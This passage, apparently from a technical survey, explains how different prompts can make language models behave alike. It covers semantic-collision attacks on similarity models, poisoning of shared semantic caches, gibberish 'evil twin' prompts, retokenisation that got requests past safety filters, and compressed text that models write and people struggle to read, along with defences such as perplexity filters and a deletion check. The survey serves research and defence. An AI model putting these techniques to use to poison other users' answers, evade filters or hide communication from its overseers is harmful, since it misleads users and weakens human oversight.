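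The two theorems are compatible because one rules out exact equality in ideal arithmetic, while the other shows that the remaining difference can be too small for a computer to store. Nikolaou and colleagues' sample of ordinary text and code probably contained few, if any, of the long repetitive sequences that cause the collapse. Von Strauss also saw a milder trend in ordinary text. Changing one token moved the last hidden state less in longer prompts, at least among the 1% of pairs where it moved least.

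### How much rounding it takes

Many systems use quantisation, which stores numbers with fewer bits to save memory and time. Von Strauss used 100,000 film reviews and web texts to test how far hidden states can be quantised before they collide, meaning that two states are identical in every bit. There were no collisions in bf16. Von Strauss then rounded the stored states to 8 bits (256 levels) and to 4 bits (16 levels). Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct still had no collisions at 8 bits, but at 4 bits it had 1,713 colliding pairs, mostly in the deeper layers.

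A simple rule explains when rounding is safe. Let m be the smallest distance between any two hidden states in a set. If rounding moves every state by less than m/2, no two states can meet, because together they cover less than the distance between them. Rounding to steps of size δ moves each entry by at most δ/2, and so moves a state with d entries by at most √d · δ/2. The states therefore stay distinct if

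δ < m/√d

The rule is sufficient but not necessary, because errors in different entries rarely all push two states towards each other. SIPIT tolerates noise up to a similar limit, which is half the smallest distance between the candidates for the next token.

The 4-bit result partly reflects crude rounding. In each layer, the largest entry in any state set the step size for all entries. If that entry is 100, the 4-bit levels are about 13 apart, and every entry smaller than 6.7 becomes zero. Von Strauss notes that finer scaling could reduce the distortion. The experiment also rounded the states after the model had run, so it shows what would be lost by storing hidden states in 4 bits, not how a model would behave if it computed with them.

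Rounding the model's weights has a different effect, because the model can still compute its hidden states in a finer format. Nikolaou and colleagues found no collisions in three models with 4-bit or 8-bit weights. The smallest distances were larger than before, by a factor of 1.5 to 2.1 at 4 bits.

### One string, several token sequences

In the theorem, two prompts are different if their tokens differ, even if a reader sees the same letters. For example, a tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might keep "probable" as one token, but the tokens "prob" and "able" spell the same word. With probability one, the two versions produce different hidden states.

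In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) measured how different those states are. They split the text of programming problems into tokens in unusual ways and compared the last hidden state with the one from the standard split, at successive stages in the training of OLMo-2-7B. The model was trained only on standard splits, so nothing directly trained it to treat the others as equivalent. The average difference still shrank during training in the layers they examined, except the final one, where it grew. The final layer differs from the one before it only by a normalisation, so these trends may partly reflect changes in the size of the states.

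The remaining differences affect the answers. Jain and colleagues had the model always choose its top token, so any variation in its replies came from the split. With unusual splits, the model usually still understood the task but failed more often on average, though it solved some problems only with an unusual split. A user who types ordinary text never encounters this problem, because the tokeniser always splits the same text the same way. But someone who can submit tokens directly can exploit it, and Jain and colleagues cite earlier work in which unusual splits got requests past safety filters.

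### What "identical" can still mean

Finding different prompts with "identical" effects therefore requires a weaker criterion than exact equality inside the model. One option is near-equality, which needs a stated measure and tolerance. The distance between hidden states depends on the layer, the number format and the typical size of the states, and it predicts behaviour poorly. In Mistral-7B, the prompts that all led to "dog" were at least 3.5 apart in the last layer, while two pieces of code that differed by one blank line were 1.1 apart. The KL divergence between output distributions is easier to interpret, and searches for functionally similar prompts use it to compare whole replies.

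The other option is to require that the model give two prompts the same answer or label. They can meet this requirement exactly, and it is easy to check whether they do. But many unrelated texts share a label, so a match is interesting only if the texts also meet a condition that makes it surprising, such as having opposite meanings.

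## Unrelated sentences that a similarity model scores as equivalent

Collisions, or unrelated sentences that a model treats as equivalent, are clearest in similarity models, because a high score for two unrelated sentences is always a mistake. Song and colleagues named such pairs semantic collisions in 2020 and built them to attack models used in four applications. Better models have since replaced those. Today the problem matters most in semantic caches, which save money by reusing a stored answer when a new question looks similar enough to an old one.

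### Weighing similarity against fluency

Given a text x, the search looks for a text c that maximises

(1 − β) · S(x, c) + β · ln P(c)

Here S is the similarity score from the model under attack, P(c) is the probability that a separate language model assigns to c, and β is a weight between 0 and 1. Even a small β has a large effect, because log-probabilities are much larger in magnitude than similarity scores. With β = 0.05, a 25-token candidate with a similarity of 0.90 and a log-probability of −80 has a total of −3.145. Another 25-token candidate with a similarity of 0.70 and a log-probability of −75 has a higher total, −3.085.

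The formula does not ensure that c is unrelated to x, so Song and colleagues removed the content words of x from the vocabulary, along with the 500 to 2,000 words that the model rated most similar to x. They checked the results with BERTScore, an automatic measure that compares texts word by word on a scale from −1 to 1. On questions from Quora, real paraphrases scored 0.68 and the collisions scored below zero.

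Many of the printed collisions are strings of words loosely related to the original sentence, although no reader would accept them as paraphrases. Those for "How can I slowly lose weight?" contain "fitness", "fat" and "burner", and one for a question about cannabis oil contains "marijuana".

### Three ways to search

The unconstrained version, which Song and colleagues call "aggressive", sets β to zero:

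1. Fill each position with a blend of all the words in the vocabulary. The model reads the weighted average of their embeddings.
2. Use gradients to adjust the weights until the similarity rises.
3. Work from left to right with beam search, replacing each blend with a real word. Rank the candidates by similarity, with the remaining blends standing in for later words.
4. Turn the result back into slightly blurred blends and repeat until the similarity stops rising.

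The regularised version adds the language model's score in step 2, with β at 0.8 or 0.85. It also restricts part of the text, such as the second half, to the most common English words.

The natural version applies the relaxation within the search, at each word position. A language model scores every possible next word given the real words chosen so far. A few gradient steps then shift these scores towards words that increase the similarity, and beam search ranks the best candidates by the full formula.

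This order gives more fluent text for two reasons. First, every prediction in the natural version follows real words, which are what a language model learns from. The regularised search instead uses predictions that follow blends of words, such as "river", "loan" and "of", and these are a poor guide to actual sentences. Second, when the regularised search picks real words, it ranks them by similarity alone, which can destroy any fluency the blends had. Much of the natural version's fluency comes from the shortlist rather than from β, which Song and colleagues set between 0 and 0.15. However, the natural version chooses each word without accounting for later ones, so its collisions usually score lower on similarity.

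### Results on four tasks

The targets were fine-tuned versions of BERT and RoBERTa, two language models from before 2020, and systems built on similar models. In paraphrase detection, a collision succeeded if the model gave it a probability above 0.5 of being a paraphrase. For document retrieval, Song and colleagues inserted collisions into irrelevant news articles that the system had ranked between 900th and 1,000th. They also tested systems that choose a chat reply from a list and systems that summarise an article by picking out its most important sentences.

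| Task and outcome | Unconstrained | Regularised | Natural |
|---|---|---|---|
| News sentences: accepted as a paraphrase | 97.8% | 81.0% | 98.6% |
| Quora questions: accepted as a paraphrase | 97.3% | 91.1% | 88.8% |
| Retrieval: article reaches the top 10 | 49.9% | 20.6% | 12.3% |
| Retrieval: article reaches the top 100 | 86.7% | 69.7% | 60.6% |
| Chat: top-ranked reply | 99.8% | 92.9% | 86.0% |
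| Summary: top-ranked sentence | 99.4% | 90.7% | 30.4% |
| Summary: among the top three sentences | 100% | 100% | 77.7% |

Song and colleagues report that unconstrained collisions received an average confidence of 97% on Quora questions and moved the median rank of irrelevant documents from 1,000 to about 10. Natural collisions got only one article in eight into the top 10, perhaps because the search topics were short phrases with narrow meanings, such as "heroic acts".

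Unconstrained collisions also scored higher than the correct answers on every task. On Quora questions, they averaged 0.98, compared with 0.90 for real paraphrases. A stricter threshold would therefore have rejected real paraphrases before it rejected the nonsensical collisions.

Whether a collision worked depended heavily on the model. Of the unconstrained collisions built for one BERT paraphrase detector, 64.5% also worked on a second BERT detector trained from a different random seed, but none worked on RoBERTa. Much of the excessive invariance of image networks is likewise specific to one network.

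### How natural the natural collisions are

Song and colleagues report no human ratings, so the printed examples are the best evidence. In one of the most fluent examples, the model gave an 83% probability that a sentence about the share terms of a company takeover was a paraphrase of one that begins "she is also a member of the united states house of representatives". The second sentence is grammatical but repeats itself by adding that she serves as a representative.

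Most of the other collisions are less fluent. A sentence about executives and their new boss collides with "in 1989 and joined the new york giants in 1990", which has no subject. The natural collision for the question about losing weight is "be able that in less long time it". In a conversation about pizza, the system's top reply was "not as impressive, its artistic production provided an environment".

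Short runs of words fit together in these texts, but the sentences rarely do. A reader might skim past one of these texts in the middle of a long article, but would notice it immediately as a chat reply. This is partly because the language models used to make the texts fluent were older ones, GPT-2 and a version of BERT adapted to predict the next word.

### Why repetition scores as fluent

A perplexity filter discards any text whose perplexity exceeds a threshold. Song and colleagues tested such a filter with GPT-2, setting the threshold to catch 90% of each type of collision and measuring how much genuine text the filter would also discard. The filter worked well against unconstrained collisions, discarding at most 5.2% of genuine text. For natural collisions, it discarded between 13.7% and 94.9%, depending on the dataset.

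The regularised collisions were also hard to filter, with losses between 15.8% and 76.5%, even though they are the least readable. They typically start with a jumble of words and end in repeated words, such as "of of of of". The filter misses them because perplexity is an average over tokens. If a text has 15 random words with a probability of 1/10,000 each, followed by 15 repeated words with a probability of 1/2 each, the random half alone has a perplexity of 10,000, but the whole text has a perplexity of about 141.

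Repeated words get high probabilities because language models learn to continue patterns. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2020) found that the probability of a phrase such as "I don't know" rises with each repetition. This was true of most phrases they tested, including randomly chosen ones. Text generated by always taking GPT-2's most probable token had a perplexity of 1.50, compared with 12.38 for human writing, and 74% of the passages ended in a loop. They suggest that people avoid stating the obvious, so human text keeps returning to less predictable words. If so, larger models trained in the same way won't solve the problem. A model with 13 billion parameters still gave good scores to the repetitive text that Macocco and colleagues examined in 2026.

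A simple remedy is to measure repetition separately. *RangeSWA* (2026) reports perplexity alongside vocabulary diversity and the share of repeated four-word sequences. *On the Importance and Evaluation of Narrativity in Natural Language AI Explanations* (2026) combines perplexity and repetition in one score, D²/ln(PPL), where D is based on the share of distinct word pairs. In the 30-word example, if the second half repeats a single word, 16 of the 29 pairs are distinct and the score is 0.06. A text with the same perplexity and no repeated pairs would score 0.20. Measuring repetition would expose the regularised collisions but not the natural ones, which rarely repeat themselves.

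### Semantic caches

A semantic cache stores each question k with its embedding E(k) and the language model's answer. When a new question q arrives, the cache computes cos(E(k), E(q)), the cosine similarity of the two embeddings. If the similarity reaches a threshold, typically 0.7 to 0.9, the cache returns the stored answer without running the model, which counts as a hit. Otherwise the model answers q, and the cache stores the new question and answer. Amazon, Microsoft and Alibaba support such caches on their cloud platforms.

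Wrong hits occur even without an attacker. *Generative Caching for Structurally Similar Prompts and Responses* (2025) tested an open-source cache called GPTCache on 10,000 prompts with similar structures, and every hit returned a wrong answer. No two prompts had the same correct answer, so any hit was bound to be wrong, and a good cache would have produced none.

In *Similarity Is Not Validity*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) replayed more realistic prompts at a strict threshold of 0.90. They counted a hit as valid if the benchmark listed the two prompts as equivalent. Only 15.8% of hits were valid on prompts from LMArena, a site where people compare chatbots, compared with 53.3% on classification prompts.

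### Paraphrase tolerance and collision resistance

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Similarity to Vulnerability* that caches can't avoid collisions without giving up much of their usefulness. They compare an embedding to a hash, a short key that a program computes from a larger piece of data. In a secure hash, flipping one bit of the input ideally flips each bit of the key with a probability of 50%. This avalanche effect makes it hard to adjust an input until it produces a chosen key. An embedding must instead give similar questions similar keys, or the cache would miss paraphrases.

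They also prove a lower bound on errors. Let h be the share of questions that produce a hit, and v the share that the stored answer would answer correctly. The share of hits that are wrong is then at least

1 − v/h

If 40% of questions produce a hit but the stored answer is right for only 30%, at least a quarter of the hits must be wrong. This bound follows from counting, and it gives no minimum error rate for a cache whose hit rate is below v, the share of questions for which the stored answer is right. The argument that the conflict is unavoidable therefore depends mainly on the comparison with hashes.

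That comparison overstates the conflict, because a cache only needs to separate questions that have different answers. With a perfect measure of meaning, it could safely accept every paraphrase. The practical obstacle is the same as for images, since deciding whether an old answer fits a new question can take almost as much understanding as answering the new question.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues built malicious queries to collide with 50 ordinary questions at a similarity threshold of 0.8. The ordinary questions then retrieved the planted answer about 86% of the time, and never did so without the attack. The rates were 81% on Amazon's caching service and 88% on Microsoft's.

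Collisions built for one embedding model also worked on another 50% to 87% of the time. Keeping the embedding model secret therefore offers less protection than you might expect from the failed transfer from BERT to RoBERTa.

A planted answer is especially dangerous because the cache returns it without a model processing it first. In a test with an AI agent that could trade shares, a user asked about market news and the cache returned a stored order to sell.

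### Mitigations and their costs

The most reliable defense is to give each user a separate cache, so nobody can receive an answer that someone else planted. But separate caches get fewer hits, which means more calls to the language model, and they store many near-duplicates.

Another option is salting, which adds a secret string to every question before the cache computes its embedding. In Zhang, Liu and colleagues' tests this lowered the attack's hit rate by at most 21 percentage points. Zhang, Yao and colleagues compared salting with other defences, each set to reject about 5% of valid hits. These are the shares of poisoned entries that each defence blocked:

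| Defence | Machine-optimised collisions | Question with a false answer appended | Question reworded to elicit a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher similarity threshold | 95.5% | 37.2% | 24.0% |
| Perplexity filter | 42.5% | 2.4% | 4.6% |
| Salting | 100% | 61.4% | 37.5% |
| Language model as judge | 100% | 69.5% | 72.3% |
| Deletion check | 98.2% | 95.6% | 82.0% |

Salting looks much better here than in the earlier test, probably because the thresholds are stricter. Raising the threshold alone blocked 95.5% of the optimised collisions. The fluent attacks in the last two columns are a better guide to how well a defence works.

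The language model judge does fairly well on them but takes 4.4 seconds per hit. *Asynchronous Verified Semantic Caching for Tiered LLM Architectures* (2026) warns that requiring a judge to approve each hit reduces the benefit of caching, and proposes running the judge in the background.

Some caches adjust themselves to stay within an error budget. In *Semantic Caches for LLM Web Services Leave Their Error Budget Unspent* (2026), the budget limits wrong hits as a share of all queries. That limit is useful for ordinary traffic but is weak protection against an attacker. A budget of 1% allows 100 wrong answers in 10,000 queries, and all 100 could be answers to the same important question.

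The deletion check, which Zhang, Yao and colleagues propose, uses the fact that a poisoned query must do two things. One part resembles the victim's question, and the rest makes the model give the false answer. The check removes pieces of the stored query and computes

largest similarity after a deletion − similarity of the full query

If the full stored query has a similarity of 0.91 to the new question, and deleting one piece raises it to 0.97, the increase of 0.06 is suspicious, because deleting part of a genuine paraphrase usually lowers the similarity. A harmless request such as "please answer briefly" would also look suspicious, so a second test checks whether the deleted words influenced the stored answer. The cache computes the embeddings in advance, and the check adds about 0.02 milliseconds per hit.

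An attack designed to defeat the check still succeeded 8.7% of the time, down from 58.7% without a defence. On the LMArena prompts, the check rejected 30.6% of all hits, although most of those were invalid anyway.

### What newer detectors add

Perplexity filters still catch gibberish with little computation, but they rely on attack text being less predictable than genuine text. *Beyond Explicit Refusals* (2026) describes planted documents that were on average more predictable than the genuine financial texts around them, so a filter for high perplexity missed them all. Zhang, Zhang and Shmatikov found in *Adversarial Decoding* (2024) that asking a language model whether a text is readable catches many low-perplexity texts that a filter misses, but this works less well on texts that an attacker has also optimised for readability.

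Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, look for a lasting change within a prompt instead of averaging over all of it. Their detector tracks the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when the model considers many continuations plausible. It compares each value with the typical entropy in the operator's fixed instructions and expresses the difference as a standardised score Z. It then keeps a running total that can't fall below zero:

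W_t = max(0, W_{t−1} + Z_t)

For scores of 0.5, −0.8, 0.3, 1, 1 and 1, the running total is 0.5, 0, 0.3, 1.3, 2.3 and 3.3. Low scores after an isolated peak bring the total back down, but a sustained run of high scores raises it until it triggers an alarm.

Alshaalan and Rodrigues tested this on harmful requests ending in machine-optimised text, and on ordinary prompts chosen to have similar perplexities. They measured AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random attack higher than a random ordinary prompt. Across six models, perplexity over the whole text had an AUROC between 0.46 and 0.51, no better than chance, as intended. Scoring each prompt by its most surprising stretch raised the AUROC to between 0.77 and 0.91, and using the running total gave between 0.82 and 0.91.

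Using a running total matters more than choosing entropy. On Llama-2-7B, a running total of token surprise, which perplexity averages, did better than one of entropy (0.92 against 0.88). Much of the failure of perplexity filters therefore comes from averaging over the whole text.

The detector needs access to the model's token probabilities, and the tests covered only attacks with a clear boundary between an ordinary request and the added text. A collision written in one consistent style throughout would have no such boundary.

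## Unreadable prompts that reproduce a readable prompt's behaviour

Two different prompts can give a language model similar output distributions, though almost certainly never identical ones. Melamed and colleagues looked for gibberish prompts that make a model reply much as it would to an ordinary request, which they call evil twins. An evil twin has to match the original prompt's distribution over whole replies, which is much stricter than matching the single score that defines a semantic collision.

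### Why the closest prompt is also the likeliest

Let p* be the original prompt, p a candidate twin and rᵢ the i-th of n replies sampled from the model after p*, where n is usually 100. The estimated KL divergence from p* to p is then

(1/n) Σ ln P(rᵢ | p*) − (1/n) Σ ln P(rᵢ | p)

The first sum doesn't contain p, so it is the same for every candidate. The candidate with the smallest estimated divergence is therefore the one with the largest Σ ln P(rᵢ | p). A sum of logarithms is the logarithm of a product, so this candidate, called the maximum-likelihood estimate, also gives the sampled replies the highest joint probability.

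Suppose two sampled replies have log-probabilities of −40 and −50 after the original prompt, −43 and −55 after candidate A, and −48 and −60 after candidate B. The estimated divergence is the average drop in log-probability, which is 4 nats for A and 9 nats for B. Someone who has only the replies can't compute these divergences, but can still run the search without the original prompt, because A's total log-probability of −98 is higher than B's −108 and so gives the same ranking.

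Melamed and colleagues ran a token-swap search (GCG) on this objective, mostly with Vicuna-7B, an open chat model. A "cold" search starts from arbitrary tokens. For a "warm" search, they gave the replies to GPT-4, a more capable model, asked it for five short prompts that could have produced them, and started from one of the five.

### One twin in detail

These are three of the printed examples, each with its divergence from the original in nats. The first twin also contains a character that doesn't display.

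| Original prompt | GPT-4's reconstruction | Evil twin |
|---|---|---|
| Offer an opinion on the problems that could arise from using AI. | 14.0: What are some issues that might be caused by the use of AI? | 4.3: True Hay jy problem которы vil causedə To use zou AI |
| Describe the star formation process. | 16.3: What leads to the creation of new stars? | 4.4: Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect |
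| Name two ways to aerate soil. | 19.4: How can I aerate soil in my garden? | 3.7: Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno |

The 4.3 nats for the first twin is a total over a whole reply. Since e^4.3 is about 74, replies to the original prompt are, in the geometric mean, about 74 times as probable after the original as after the twin. For GPT-4's reconstruction, the ratio is about 1.2 million. The twin is much closer to the original, but someone who could compute both probabilities of a typical reply would still have strong evidence of which prompt produced it. Over a 100-token reply, 4.3 nats averages 0.043 nats per token, or a difference of about 4% in each token's probability, which a person reading the replies might not notice.

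However, a KL divergence of 4.3 nats doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. Melamed and colleagues chose KL divergence partly because it limits the total variation distance, which is the largest difference in the probability of any set of replies under the two prompts. The limit is the square root of half the divergence. At 4.3 nats the limit is 1.47, which is uninformative because probabilities can't differ by more than 1. In principle, a prompt with this divergence could produce the original prompt's replies one time in 74 and something unrelated the rest of the time.

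The actual replies are more reassuring. GPT-4 rated how well Vicuna-7B's replies to 100 twins answered the original prompts, and gave 71 the top score on a three-point scale and only 7 the lowest.

GPT-4's reconstructions sound like good paraphrases but have high divergences. The first no longer asks for an opinion, and the third no longer asks for two ways, though the third twin contains both "ways" and "két", the Hungarian word for "two". Such omissions increase divergence, as do differences in format or tone that a reader would ignore. GPT-4 also had to guess from the replies alone, while the search could test each candidate on Vicuna. The comparison therefore doesn't show that garbled prompts are inherently more effective than clear ones.

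### Results on 100 prompts

Melamed and colleagues repeated the comparison on 100 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. The table gives the share of prompts on which each kind of search found a closer match than the one it was compared with, with ties split evenly.

| Search | Closer than GPT-4's reconstruction | Closer than the plain warm-started search |
|---|---|---|
| Cold start | 54% | 10% |
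| Warm start | 92% | – |
| Warm start with a fluency penalty | 81% | 30% |
| Warm start with tokens common in English | 94% | 56% |

Much of the success comes from the warm start, in which the search begins with a suggestion from GPT-4 and improves on it. From a cold start, the search did about as well as GPT-4. Some searches also ended far from the original. For the sentence "I started eating healthier", for example, the warm-started search lowered the divergence only from 41.8 nats to 23.9.

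### Attempts to make twins readable

The fluency penalty adds −γ · ln P(p) to the loss, which raises the loss more for less probable prompts. With γ at 0.05, the penalty worsened the match on 70% of prompts, but the resulting prompts still beat GPT-4's reconstructions on 81%.

That second figure is less impressive than it sounds, because these prompts are fluent only compared with the other twins. The one for "When were atomic weapons first used?" is "createdhöokercussionгда when atomic weapons född used". This is not natural English, though its divergence of 0.7 nats is the lowest of any version for that question.

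Melamed and colleagues also removed about 15,000 of the model's 32,000 tokens, keeping those that appeared in a sample of English text. This eliminated the foreign letters and odd symbols, but the prompts were still garbled and the match didn't improve significantly.

Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026) argue in *BayesPrompt* that unreadable prompts arise because the likelihood leaves out a prior, meaning how probable each prompt is to begin with. Sampling prompts in proportion to likelihood times prior produced far more readable questions but slightly lowered confidence in the target answer. The missing prior isn't the whole explanation, because a token-swap search with a random start still produced gibberish when they added the prior.

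### Transfer to other models

If a twin exploited a quirk of Vicuna, it should fail on other models. Melamed and colleagues gave the 100 Vicuna twins to models from 2023 and 2024, again with GPT-4 as the judge. Gemini Pro's replies got the top score for 75 twins and GPT-4's for 62. Claude 3 Haiku was the only model whose replies got the top score for fewer than 50 twins, with 36.

This standard is much looser than requiring a small divergence. A reply about aerating soil can get full marks even if its distribution differs greatly from the original's. Many twins also contain words that reveal the topic, and a person who saw "aerate soil" and "ways" might guess the request. The test didn't compare the twins with a plain list of those words, so it can't show how much the strange tokens contributed.

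The Pythia models, which share a design and training data but differ in size, allow a stricter test based on divergence. Twins found on the smallest model, with 70 million parameters, had an average divergence of 13.3 nats on that model but 28.5 on the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Twins found on the larger model averaged 19.7 nats there and 18.0 on the smallest. Prompts therefore transferred well from large models to small ones but poorly from small to large.

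### Which tokens matter

If a twin works as a bag of keywords padded with other tokens, the order of its tokens should matter little. Melamed and colleagues tested this by shuffling the tokens of each original prompt and its twin and comparing how much their output distributions changed. Shuffling changed the original's output more than the twin's for nearly every pair in the Pythia models and for 97% of pairs in Phi-2. In Mistral-7B, the original's output changed more for only 25% of pairs, so token order usually mattered more for the twin. In Vicuna, the figure was 52% for cold-started twins and 39% for warm-started ones. The keyword explanation therefore fits some models better than others.

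Next they replaced single tokens with a placeholder for an unknown token. This generally changed the output distribution more in twins than in originals. In Pythia, Vicuna and Phi-2, all but a few of the replacements in twins had some effect, whereas most should have had none if the twins were mostly padding.

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) searched for ten-token prompts that made Pythia-6.9B produce a particular continuation, about eight tokens long on average, when the model always chose the most probable next token. They then deleted tokens one by one for as long as the continuation stayed the same. They could delete at least one token from 73% of the 208 prompts, and about a fifth of all tokens overall. The search had to fill all ten positions, even when fewer tokens would have produced the same continuation.

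The remaining tokens differed greatly in importance. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried each of 10,000 common tokens in every position:

- **The last token** could hardly ever change without ruining the continuation. Together with the first token of the reply, it usually formed a natural pair, about as common in the training data as pairs in ordinary text. Most neighbouring tokens within the prompts never occurred together in that data.
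- **Keywords** had few substitutes, often with related meanings, such as "Irish" for "Ireland".
- **Fillers** had many unrelated substitutes, although the model still needed some token in that position.

One target was a critic's verdict that a film is "a mess". The prompt for it looks like nonsense, but the word "critics" and the opening quotation mark at the end could not be deleted.

The two sets of results differ partly because the papers used different tests. Melamed and colleagues used one unusual replacement and measured any change in the distribution. Rakotonirina and colleagues tried thousands of ordinary replacements and checked only the top-token reply, which can stay the same even when the probabilities change.

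People can also identify some of the important tokens. The four researchers marked the tokens that looked important, and these had a median of 2 substitutes, compared with 15 for the others. But they could see the continuation while marking, which made the task much easier than predicting the continuation from the prompt.

Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, extended the analysis to 17 open models with up to 3 billion parameters, and to a small model they trained on children's stories. They deleted each token in turn and measured the divergence this caused. One token, often punctuation, usually had by far the largest effect. In the story model, one twin was a string of unrelated words ending in "dancers" and a full stop. Deleting the full stop caused a divergence of 16.2 nats, while no other deletion caused more than 2.8.

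Ordinary prompts show the same dependence. In the sentence that this twin imitates, the full stop was also the most influential token, at 14.8 nats. This large effect isn't surprising, because a full stop determines whether the model's next word starts a new sentence. A clearer difference is that twins use more words that are rare in the training data. Melamed, McCabe and Huang suggest that models may have learned too little about such tokens, which might give these tokens stronger effects during the search.

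### What happens inside the model

A model can give similar replies to two prompts that it processes differently. Melamed, McCabe and Huang trained a simple classifier at each layer on the hidden states at the last position. These classifiers told twins from ordinary prompts with high accuracy, even when they used only a few entries of each state. When trained to separate two sets of ordinary prompts, they scored close to chance. An operator could use such a classifier to detect machine-made prompts before the model replies.

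The entries that separate the two groups apparently don't explain why twins work. Setting them to zero changed the model's predictions, but in most layers it affected twins about as much as ordinary prompts.

To see where the outputs of a twin and its original converge, the researchers converted the last position's hidden state at every layer into a next-token distribution, as if that layer were the final one. In chat models, the two distributions started out similar, diverged in the middle layers and converged sharply in the last few. In models without chat training, they differed more from the start. The early similarity may arise because chat models usually receive every prompt inside a fixed template, so the last token is the same for both. The late convergence is more informative because it shows that a pair can have very similar outputs even though their middle-layer states lead to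 quite different distributions.

### "Unnatural languages"

Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, asked whether models can extract facts from garbled text, as well as follow it. Their search looks for a string from which a model can reconstruct a given sentence:

1. Shuffle the sentence's words and insert some exclamation marks.
2. Use token-swap search on two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, to propose replacements.
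3. Keep the string from which both models together are most likely to reproduce the original sentence, for instance when asked to translate it into ordinary language.
4. Repeat until the string stops improving.

They then asked ordinary questions about the garbled text. One set concerned invented entities, so models couldn't answer from memory, and another consisted of 100 fairly easy maths problems. The shuffled text from step 1 served as a baseline. These are the average shares of correct answers:

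| Questions and models | Original text | Shuffled text | Optimised text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts, the two search models | 93% | 48% | 90% |
| Invented facts, five other models | 98% | 54% | 80% |
| Maths problems, the two search models | 74% | 16% | 31% |
| Maths problems, five other models | 88% | 27% | 54% |

The shuffled text contains all the original words, so the search must have added something useful beyond keywords. Whatever it added also helped models not used in the search. But the maths results show that much is lost when an answer depends on how several facts fit together.

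Duan and colleagues propose that models filter out the noise, identify the keywords and infer how they relate. The evidence for filtering is fairly direct. When they deleted each token in turn, removing a word from the original sentence usually shifted the final hidden state further than removing an added one.

Their evidence for the reordering is weaker. They report that the representations of the garbled and original texts grow more similar as the model reads the question. But later tokens can't change earlier hidden states, so the comparison must include the question, which is the same in both inputs and would by itself cause some of the increase. They also converted middle-layer states into words and found fragments in a more sensible order, such as "he sold" from a text in which those words were apart, but they base this on a few examples.

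Calling such strings a "language" is an overstatement, because much of their meaning comes from English words that survive in them. When Duan and colleagues started the search without the original words and barred it from using them, performance was much worse.

Garbled instructions can also serve as training data. Duan and colleagues trained three models on 1,000 pairs of garbled instructions and normal answers, and compared them with models trained on the readable instructions. The models trained on garbled instructions won 47% to 52% of comparisons. The answers alone seem to account for part of this result. On a separate benchmark, Gemma-2-9B scored 60.5% after training on either kind of instruction and 58.2% after training on answers with no instructions. The gap was much larger for Llama-3-70B, which scored 74.8% with garbled instructions and 63.1% with none.

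### Text that models write for other models

Twins and unnatural languages come from searches that take a lot of compute, but models can also write text that people struggle to read when asked to. In *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026) asked a model to compress a document for another model, without regard for human readers. The model could mix languages and replace phrases with symbols, emoji or abbreviations. Under Llama-3-8B, the average perplexity was 9.6 for the originals, 11.3 for ordinary summaries and 176.6 for the compressed texts.

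Zhu and colleagues compared paid university students with Gemini 3.1 Pro on 10 long passages, each with three multiple-choice questions. The students answered from either the original or the compressed text. Their accuracy fell on the compressed texts, while Gemini's stayed high. This is direct evidence that a model can easily understand text that people find hard, but the test had only 30 questions, and Gemini had written the compressed texts itself.

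Whether a text is unreadable also depends on the reader. The paper includes a court judgment compressed into Chinese terms, legal abbreviations, dates and arrows. A lawyer who knows Chinese could probably work out much of it, which isn't true of most evil twins. Part of Gemini's advantage may be that it can process more languages and notations than a typical student.

Other models could often read these texts too. On a larger set of questions, six models kept at least 95% of the accuracy they had with the original texts when they used versions compressed by GPT-5.4. They kept 85% to 91% with Gemini's versions and 74% to 81% with those from the model Kimi. GPT-5.4 compressed less than the others in a separate test, which probably helps explain its lead. The main result, 99.5% of the original accuracy at 27.9% of the length, is therefore near the top of the range. Compressed texts can also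 require more reasoning from the model that reads them. For example, DeepSeek's model wrote more than five times as much reasoning when it answered from Kimi's versions.

### Hiding a system prompt

Unreadable prompts can be used to protect a system prompt, the instructions a company gives a model before users talk to it. Users can often trick a model into revealing these instructions. *Prompt Obfuscation for Large Language Models* (Pape, Mavali and colleagues, 2024) replaces them with a prompt that has the same effect but is hard to interpret. The search for this prompt starts from random tokens and minimises the difference between the model's outputs under the two prompts across 640 user questions.

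They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and measured how similar the replies were using BLEU, which scores overlap in short word sequences from 0 to 100. Two sets of replies to the same system prompt scored 37 rather than 100 because the model samples its replies at random. Replies generated with the ten-token replacements scored 33, compared with 18 for replies generated without a system prompt.

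The replacements reproduced the original prompts' behaviour but also revealed their instructions. The one for "Reply with a pirate accent" contains the words "Speak pirate tone", and one for a robot style contains "Use robotic behavior". Pape and colleagues then reversed the fluency penalty so that the search favoured improbable text. The prompts became less readable, but their outputs matched the originals' less closely. This fits the evidence from evil twins, in which recognisable keywords produce much of the effect.

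Soft prompts avoid the problem, because their vectors don't have to correspond to words. They scored 40, slightly above the original prompt's match with itself. Pape and colleagues reported the best score reached at any point in the search, which favours the optimised prompts, so the higher score doesn't mean soft prompts are better than the original. An attacker with full access to the model and the vectors could still recover individual words, but no meaningful text. Obfuscation hides only the wording, so anyone who obtained the vectors and could feed them into the same model would get the same behaviour without understanding the instructions.

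## Recovering a readable prompt from the outputs it produced

Searches for evil twins usually return gibberish, even when a readable prompt produced the target outputs. That readable prompt fits its own outputs better than any other, so a good enough search should find it or a similar prompt. Hu and colleagues came much closer to doing this in September 2026 with a method called SALVE (Search-Aided Latent Verbalization). They tested it on a hard case where the outputs are lists of numbers and the hidden prompt is about an animal.

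### Earlier work on inverting language models

Morris, Zhao and colleagues (*Language Model Inversion*, 2023) defined the problem as recovering a hidden prompt from a model's next-token probabilities. To check how long a model's output retains traces of a word, they first replaced one word with a synonym in each of 100 Wikipedia texts and compared the distributions at later positions. The KL divergence could fall to zero at distant positions, but many of the bits storing the distributions still differed. KL divergence gives most weight to likely tokens, and much of the remaining information was in the probabilities of unlikely ones.

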